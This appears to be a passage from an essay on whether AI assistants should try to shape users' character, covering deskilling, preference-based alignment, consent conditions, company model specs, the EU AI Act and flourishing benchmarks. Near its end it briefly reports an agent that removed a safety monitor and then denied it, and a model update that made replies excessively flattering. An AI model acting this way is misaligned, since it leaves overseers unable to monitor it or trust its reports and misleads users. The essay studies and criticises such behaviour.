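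The argument is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The scoping review found that most work on moral deskilling is conceptual. The evidence is better for other skills, and includes the experiment in which students given access to ChatGPT did worse in a later mathematics exam. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues that found AI assistance made people less persistent and worse at working alone. Moral judgment may be more robust, because people keep practising it at home and at work even if they consult a chatbot.

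Deskilling is a strong objection to an assistant that delivers verdicts, but a weaker one to an assistant that trains its users. O'Neill and colleagues distinguish help given before a decision, which can include training, from help during it. Flora, for example, might practise noticing how her choices affect other people, and then visit her grandmother without the assistant. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), which draws on Vallor, suggests that people who attend to virtue and to what is happening to their own abilities might lose some technical skills but gain in judgment. The worry about deskilling therefore gives designers a reason to care about at least one part of users' characters, their ability to judge for themselves.

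### The trouble with clerks

An assistant with no concern for character avoids most of these objections, but it can still do harm. In Tay's example, someone forgets a friend's birthday and asks a chatbot to write an apology. The chatbot produces a good one in seconds without asking why the person forgot or what would restore the friend's trust. The person gets better at sending apologies without becoming more considerate. If the chatbot is also sycophantic, it may persuade the person that the friend is overreacting.

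Even a system that only enforces good conduct might change what people are like. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model people who deal with each other through AI agents and can either cooperate or cheat. The material payoffs are T for cheating a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual cheating and S for being cheated, with T > R > P > S. Selfish people care only about these payoffs. Conditional cooperators get an extra benefit *b* from mutual cooperation, and will cooperate if they think the other person is likely enough to do the same. The probability they require is

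κ = (P − S) / (R + b − T + P − S).

If T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0 and *b* is 3, then κ is one half. So when fewer than half the population are conditional cooperators, everyone cheats, despite the cooperators' good will.

Suppose people can use a "moral AI" that is unable to cheat, and others can see that they use it. Conditional cooperators will then cooperate with its users, which makes some cooperation possible. But a selfish person can cheat those users and get a payoff of 5 while they get 0. Selfish people do better on average, and in the model, whichever type does better becomes more common. Conditional cooperators become rarer until nobody wants the moral AI, and the population ends up more selfish than it began. If people can refuse to deal with anyone whose AI is able to cheat, this pressure disappears in one possible outcome but not in others.

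This result is purely theoretical. It describes which people prosper, not how any individual's character changes, and real societies also shame and punish cheats. But it undermines the assumption that a system that makes people behave well must leave their characters as good as before.

The charge of flattery is easier to answer, since designers can set a standard for an assistant's replies without giving it a goal for the user. Such a standard would deal with the forgotten birthday fairly well, but it would not help a man who has asked for twenty angry messages to his brother about their father's will. Each message may be accurate and each request reasonable on its own, so only an assistant that paid some attention to how he was changing would notice anything wrong. It could mention the number of messages once, ask whether they are doing what he hoped, and write the next one if he still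 wants it.

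## What would value alignment require of such goals?

An assistant that remarks on a man's twentieth angry message to his brother is already acting on a small concern for the kind of person he is becoming. Laukkonen and colleagues want to go much further. In their view, current safety training steers a system away from failures but gives it no particular goal to pursue. They would add positive goals, such as each user's own idea of a good life. They suspect that a system pursuing such goals would flatter people less than one whose makers patch each fault after it appears. That may be right, but someone then has to decide which goals the system should pursue and when it should stop.

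The simplest answer is to take the destination from the person's preferences, which engineers already know how to learn from choices and ratings.

### Against preferences as the target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual approach to alignment is mistaken. They call it "preferentist" because it treats preferences as an adequate account of what people value, and satisfying them as the goal of both rational people and well-behaved machines.

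One of their complaints is that a ranking leaves out too much. Suppose the woman who envies her sister prefers evenings without her. The reason may be envy, the sister's unkindness, or just tiredness after work, but a system that had learned only the ranking would arrange fewer family dinners in all three cases. Words like "petty" and "generous", which philosophers call thick concepts, carry more information because they describe conduct and judge it at the same time. They let the woman think "that was petty of me", which a ranking of dinners can't express.

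Another objection is that people's values may not fit on a single scale. Suppose a woman can't choose between being close to her sister and keeping the rivalry that makes her work hard. If she valued the two exactly equally, an extra £100 in salary from keeping the rivalry should make her prefer it. It doesn't, so the options aren't equal, yet neither is better. No pair of numbers can represent that, so a system that assigns them anyway makes part of her decision for her.

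Finally, expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, covers how to pursue preferences consistently but not which preferences are acceptable, so a man who schemes consistently to ruin his brother can satisfy it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and have everyone affected negotiate those standards. We already judge coaches and passport clerks in roughly this way. The approach explains why an assistant shouldn't help the woman spread a rumour about her sister, however much she wants to. It works less well for new roles. People haven't agreed on what a companion app owes its users, and the companies that sell such apps could spend the most to influence the negotiation. The assistant also can't learn from its role what she wants to become, only how to behave while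 helping her.

A defender of preferences could answer that engineers should use better ones, such as the preferences people have about their own preferences, or those they would have with full information. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) reply that every such repair relies on a judgment that the preferences themselves don't supply. Someone has to decide what counts as full information, or which conditions, such as addiction, disqualify a choice. This seems correct. Carroll's models of changeable preferences had the same problem when Bob and Diana had identical scores.

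### Thicker descriptions of values

Many AI companies now write their principles in plain English and rely on a language model to interpret them. Edelman and colleagues think this is also too loose. If a student asks a model that has been told to be helpful for the answers to a take-home exam, it could supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without answering the questions. The word "helpful" doesn't settle which it should do. Members of the public who help write such principles have produced lines like "The AI should be fun". They have also offered slogans like "Family Values", and a system can't easily tell whether someone who writes this is describing what they care about or which side they are on.

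They instead want "thick models of value", which restrict what counts as a value as grammar restricts what counts as a sentence, without deciding what anyone should say. A model might admit only things people care about for their own sake, which would exclude acquiring wealth. It might require that a value grew out of a real moral situation, or that it holds up across many people and circumstances. Or it might require that the person who holds a new value sees it as an improvement on an earlier one.

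This last idea matters most for character because it offers a way to tell growth from drift. Someone torn between honesty and tact may come to see that respect for the listener explains when each matters, and can then say what their earlier values missed. Someone who has slowly come to care about follower counts usually can't give that kind of explanation.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried such a method in *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about divisive questions, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It steered people away from "pro-life" and "pro-choice" and asked what they would pay attention to when deciding what to say to her. Participants then read stories about people who had moved from one value to another, and voted on whether those people had become wiser. Afterwards,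 89% said the process had represented them well.

That is an impressive figure for this topic, but converted Bob would also say that he had become wiser, since he used to trust the newspapers and now sees through them. The test of improvement therefore has the same weakness as later endorsement when used on its own. Its advantage is that Bob has to give a reason, which other people can examine, and his reason rests on false claims. The companion app's users, however, could give a good reason for having become more forgiving, and other people would learn nothing about the app from it.

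The restrictions aren't neutral either. A woman who grew up poor may care about money and reject the idea that it is only a means to something else. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical. Even so, her own account of what she is trying to become, and why, is a better starting point for alignment than a record of her clicks.

### Conditions on the goal

The earlier arguments about consent, manipulation and lock-in suggest six conditions on what an assistant may do with a description of someone's values, even a good one.

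The ideal should come from the person, but people sometimes bring terrible ideals. A girl with anorexia may sincerely ask for help becoming more disciplined about food. So this condition is necessary but not sufficient. The assistant may refuse to help with an ideal, and sometimes must, but refusing doesn't entitle it to secretly pursue a different one. If a person has no ideal to offer, the assistant should have no goal for their character.

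An assistant that tries to change someone's character should do so openly and through reasons. This is more workable if it means that the person knows what kind of thing the assistant will do, has agreed to it, and can ask for the reason behind any part of it. Requiring every change to come from an argument would rule out practice, which is how most change in character happens. A woman who rings her sister every week may become fonder of her without thinking of any argument for it. Announcing each step can also spoil it, as when a coach explains that the next compliment is meant to build confidence.

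The agent should stay uncertain about what is good for the woman. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues showed why uncertainty can make a machine defer to people. Suppose the assistant is considering inviting the sister to dinner on the woman's behalf. Let U be the good this would do the woman, which the assistant doesn't know. Inviting the sister without asking is worth E[U], the probability-weighted average of U, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the woman would agree only when the dinner would do her good, asking her first is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than either alternative. Say there is an 80% chance that the dinner is worth 10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Going ahead without asking is worth 8 − 4 = 4, while asking is worth 8. If the assistant were certain that the dinner would help, it would gain nothing by asking.

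The result assumes that she judges well. If she gives the wrong answer a share *q* of the time, asking is worth 8(1 − *q*) − 4*q* = 8 − 12*q*, which is less than 4 once *q* exceeds one third. This is a serious weakness for goals about character. An assistant trying to cure her envy already has a reason to think she judges invitations to her sister badly, so by this calculation it should stop asking her. The assistant therefore has to be uncertain whether her envy is a flaw at all, and her right to refuse shouldn't depend on its estimate of her judgment. But an assistant that is too uncertain would query every request, which would make it annoying to use.

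A person who sets an aim should be able to revise or end it. An objection is that people sometimes set an aim because they expect their resolve to weaken.

The agent also should not obstruct later changes of mind, and providing a way to stop is not enough to ensure this. An assistant helping a woman overcome envy of her sister could honour every request to stop and still make such requests rare, by praising her progress whenever she hesitates or never mentioning that some sisters thrive on rivalry. Obstruction is hard to define exactly, but one useful test is whether she could still understand a good argument for going back and act on it, which is close to Ammann's test of whether a person can stop or redirect a change. This is more useful than asking whether the assistant made a reversal less likely, because a woman who has become generous seldom wants her envy back, so every success would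 count as obstruction.

Finally, someone outside the company should be able to check the effects. Edelman and colleagues show why the company's own word isn't enough. A user's wish for meaningful connection becomes "daily active users" for the platform and then quarterly revenue for investors, so a system can do exactly what its operator intends and still fail the user. But the best evidence about someone's character is also what they would least like a stranger to read. Inspectors could avoid some of this intrusion by questioning volunteers with and without a feature and comparing their answers, without reading anyone's conversations. They would still have to use their own values to decide which changes are bad.

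### When someone asks to be held to an aim

These conditions conflict most sharply when a person asks an assistant not to let them give up, as Alice did before she asked for a burger. If the ideal comes from Alice, the assistant should refuse to order the burger, but if she can end the aim at any time, it should place the order.

Britain's GAMSTOP scheme for gamblers works on a similar principle. Those who sign up choose to be shut out of licensed gambling websites for six months, a year or five years, and can't cancel early. Few people think this wrongs a gambler who changes his mind in week three. He chose the terms, he knows when they end, and nobody tries to change his attitude to gambling in the meantime, so he is free to go on thinking that signing up was a mistake.

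The scheme restricts what he can do without trying to change him, which suggests treating restriction and persuasion differently. An assistant could hold Alice to a restriction she chose, for example by refusing to order fast food until the morning, if it is short and she can see when it ends. It should not spend the evening persuading her to want salad after she has told it to stop, because persuasion, unlike a restriction, removes her objection if it works.

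The drawback of this rule is that some people would have been grateful to an assistant that kept arguing. A drinker who tells it to be quiet on a bad night may be one of them. We let friends and doctors persist in such cases, partly because they know the person and answer for the result.

An assistant's uncertainty about what a person wants can also get in the way of that person's ideal. An assistant that is properly unsure might ask the woman every week whether she still wants to be less envious. This protects her freedom to stop, but it also raises a doubt each week, just as asking a priest every month whether he still believes in God would. A single review on a date she chooses would be better.

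### What the companies have published

OpenAI's rules on how its models may influence users have changed somewhat. In May 2024 it published the first version of its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among that version's defaults. A later version, announced in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, told models to help users make their own best decisions and to avoid steering them "with an agenda". In October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

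The first default suits a clerk, but strengthening people's ability to choose is closer to a teacher's aim, since it concerns what users will be like after the conversation. This aim is modest and easier to defend than most. Still, it is in slight tension with OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal and not one for its models to pursue on their own.

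*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a new passage warning that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism or worse. The passage gives the example of an angry email that the user might regret on reflection. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think it through, but it may not treat its prediction of what the user would decide as the user's actual decision. This rule also works well for the tenant who wanted to be patient but has no hot water.

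Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, approves of much of this but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. He also regrets that OpenAI removed its instruction to love humanity when it cut back its guidance on style. If the last section's argument is right, removing it may have been prudent, because love can lead to meddling in people's lives as well as helping them.

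Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on character than on rules. The company wants its model, Claude, to help out of care for users' "overall flourishing", which comes closer to a goal for the whole person than anything in OpenAI's definition of agency. But it limits this goal by asking Claude to respect people's right to decide matters within their own lives. If Claude disagrees with how a user wants a bug fixed, it can voice its concerns but should fix the bug the user's way. It should also avoid flattery and not encourage people to rely on it when that isn't in their interest. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", so Claude needn't teach someone who only wants working code, but it should give different help to someone who wants to become a better programmer.

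Claude is supposed to draw on what humanity has learned about being a good presence in someone's life, rather than impose its own idea of the good. Anthropic says, for example, that people generally see manipulation and fostering isolation as corrosive, moralising as disrespectful, and support for a person's growth as a sign of care. This guidance is sensible but limited, because traditions disagree about what growth is. For example, a Benedictine abbot and a career coach would give the woman different advice about her ambition.

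Both companies ask their models to consider what a person would think on reflection. That doesn't settle the case of someone like Alice, who asks to be held to an aim and later rejects it. OpenAI's rule that a forecast is not a decision doesn't help, because Alice made both decisions herself. Anthropic's test could favour the first if she was calm when she made it, or the second if she had learned something since. The model would have to judge which decision was more reflective, and so would be choosing for her.

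It also matters who can switch these protections off. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of OpenAI's rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. It is reasonable to let a user change a default about her own agency, but much less so to let the developer of a companion app change it for her. Anthropic gives users some entitlements that businesses using Claude can't override, including that Claude won't manipulate users against their interests. The maker of the forgiving app might reply that forgiveness is in its users' interests. A ban on manipulation of any kind would leave less room for that argument.

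Microsoft's draft code of conduct focuses instead on keeping people in meaningful control of very powerful systems. Microsoft published the draft in September 2026, and it is meant to guide the company's models from 2027, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. The rules reported by Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, forbid models to resist shutdown or hide their reasoning.

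Such rules support two of the six conditions, since an assistant that hides its reasoning can't be open about its means, and one that resists shutdown tries to stop people from ending its aim. But control over a model doesn't by itself protect people from its influence. The users of a companion app could all be able to turn it off and never want to. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) presents the company's draft for comment, and OpenAI has also asked the public where it disagrees with the new Spec, but both companies are free to ignore the replies.

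### The European rule

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only under several conditions. The technique must have the aim or effect of "materially distorting the behaviour of a person" by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A companion ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

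The article fits a chatbot that frightens a pensioner into emptying a savings account, but it fits the forgiving app badly. Secretly tuning the app to change its users may well count as manipulative. But a user who accepts a price rise knows the new price, can afford it, and makes an informed decision by the standards she now has. The app has changed those standards without impairing her ability to apply them. It would also be hard to call a few pounds a month significant harm, though the harm might be greater if she also forgave a violent husband.

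A lawyer for the users could rely on the words "aim or effect", which cover distortion the maker didn't intend. According to the Act's preamble, harm can also accumulate over time, so a regulator might treat a year of conversations as one technique and the user's new tolerance as its effect. The regulator would still have to identify a harmful decision, and a person whose values have changed may make many small decisions, none of them harmful enough to meet the Act's threshold.

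There are good reasons to draft the law narrowly. A ban on changing people's values by hidden means, with no requirement of harm, might cover a novelist's chatbot that makes readers sympathise with a thief. Legislators can also define a distorted decision more easily than a distorted value, because they can ask what the person would have decided if they had known the facts. But a narrow law leaves the slower kind of influence mostly to the companies' own rules.

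### Checking the rules against the results

Outsiders know what to look for when a rule is published, so the rule is useful even when a company breaks it. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although the company's Model Spec prohibited this, as *SpecEval* (2025) recounts. *SpecEval* tested whether 16 models from six developers follow their own makers' specifications, and found compliance gaps of up to 20% between them. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the latest Spec. Constantin notes that a week before publishing that Spec, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

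*HumanAgencyBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, comes closer to the subject of character. It scored assistants on six kinds of behaviour, including whether they encourage learning, leave important decisions to the user and refrain from trying to change the user's values. Overall, support for agency was low to moderate, and Anthropic's models did best, but they did worst at leaving users' values alone. This may be because Claude pushes its values on people, or because it openly questions what they tell it, as a friend does. A benchmark that penalises both equally can't distinguish persuasion from manipulation.

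*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, by Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, used 1,229 questions to score 28 models on seven parts of a good life, such as close relationships, finances, and character and virtue. The best model scored 72 out of 100. The researchers combined the seven scores with a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when scores are uneven. A model with 90 on six parts and 30 on the seventh would have an ordinary average of 81 but a geometric mean of 77.

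The seventh part might well be faith and spirituality, one of the models' weakest areas. A believer may be glad that the benchmark includes it, while an atheist might ask why an assistant should lose marks for neglecting it. Because the benchmark uses a geometric mean, a model can't make up for a low score on one part with high scores on others, so a company that trained its models to do well on it would be adopting its picture of the good life for every user. A high score would therefore be as much evidence that a model fails the first condition as that it meets it, unless the model brought up faith only with people who cared about it.

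Newer models may score very differently on both. A more lasting limitation is that the benchmarks grade what a model writes, while the sixth condition concerns how that writing affects readers. The two-week follow-ups in Hong Kong and the trial of intellectual humility came closer to measuring that effect, but such studies cost far more per model than a set of questions.

### From request to change of mind

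In March the woman tells her assistant that envy is spoiling her friendship with her sister. The assistant doesn't know what she wants, so it asks what would be different if the envy went. She says she would ring her sister the same day her sister had good news, instead of leaving it until the weekend. That gives the assistant an aim in her own terms. It is a better aim than reducing how often she reports feeling envious, which she could achieve by avoiding her sister. The assistant suggests that she write down what each piece of news seems to take from her, then ring. It explains why this might help and admits that it might not. She asks it to keep the aim in mind until the end of June and to check with her then. Because she reads her sister's professional profile at midnight, she also asks the assistant to block it until the same date, and not to let her give up.

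By May she rings her sister on the same day, and the two of them have been to the seaside. She has also mentioned a colleague's bonus with some bitterness, but the assistant should not extend the exercise to colleagues, because the aim she set was only about her sister. She has begun using the assistant to rehearse every call. By Anthropic's test this is probably reliance she wouldn't endorse, since she wanted to be closer to her sister, and the assistant can tell her so.

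Then the woman's parents give her sister the deposit for a house. She is furious and says it is unfair. Everything the assistant remembers about her suggests envy, but her parents may really have been unfair, so the assistant should ask what happened. If they helped one daughter and not the other for no good reason, her anger is justified, and the assistant can help her raise it with them. If they paid for her degree ten years earlier, the assistant can mention that. In either case, it should allow that she may be right, even about whether she was ever as envious as she thought.

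In June she misses a promotion. She decides that the rivalry had kept her sharp and tells the assistant to drop the whole project. The assistant can remind her once of what she said in March, including her request not to let her give up, and ask whether she wants to wait a few days. She says no. The assistant then stops, and it doesn't pursue the aim indirectly, such as by suggesting restaurants near her sister's flat. The block on the profile can stay until the end of the month, because she agreed to it and it only keeps her from a web page. If she complains about the block during that time, the assistant shouldn't try to change her mind.

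An outside inspector would find her case fairly easy to judge, since she left and the inspector could see from the record how the assistant responded. Another woman with the same aim might still be happily ringing her sister in July. A survey couldn't establish whether she had never wanted to stop or had wavered in June and been encouraged a little too much by the assistant, because she would give the same answers either way.
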